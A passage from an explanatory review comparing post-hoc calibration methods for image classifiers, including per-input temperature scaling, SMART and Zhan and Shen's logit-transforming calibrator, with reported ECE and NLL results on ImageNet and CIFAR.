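where $q$ is the fraction of calibration examples with confidence no higher than the input's. They fit the two positive numbers $a$ and $b$ with the NLL. On ImageNet, ECE was 1.58 per cent for a ResNet-50 and 2.49 for ViT-B/16, compared with 2.26 and 3.28 for a single temperature. SMART's published figures are much lower, but its figure for ViT-B/16 with the NLL, 3.62, is higher.

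This formula always gives the least confident predictions the highest temperature, whereas SMART gave higher temperatures to the ResNet-50's predictions with larger gaps. Both papers report an improvement over a single temperature on that architecture, and neither tests the other's method.

Chakraborty and colleagues also ran the harder test, fitting the calibrators to clean CIFAR-100 images and applying them unchanged to corrupted ones. For ViT-B/16 at the highest severity, ECE was 33.0 per cent without correction, 29.3 with a single temperature and 9.9 with their method. The single-temperature baseline looks weak, since it lowered ECE only from 10.8 to 9.4 per cent even on clean images. But the remaining 9.9 per cent suggests how much harder calibration is without labels from the shifted data.

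A temperature, even one chosen for each input, multiplies all gaps within that input by the same number. *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* avoids this by learning one nonlinear function of the logits, which it applies to every input. Zhan and Shen let the function vary between inputs as well. Their calibrator changes each logit $u$ to

$$\alpha\,\bigl(u + h(u; v)\bigr)$$

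where $v$ contains, by default, the two largest probabilities, and therefore the probability gap. The network $h$ can change only more slowly than $u$ itself, so a higher logit always stays higher. For the photograph with logits (6, 3, 1), this function could shrink the gap between cat and dog more than the gap between dog and fox.

Zhan and Shen report that their method had the lowest NLL and ECE of the post-hoc methods they tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, its ECE was 1.89 per cent, compared with 3.43 per cent for the best competitor. On ImageNet, it only matched the shared nonlinear function. The CIFAR results suggest that a calibrator can use the top two probabilities to improve confidence estimates without giving up a proper loss.
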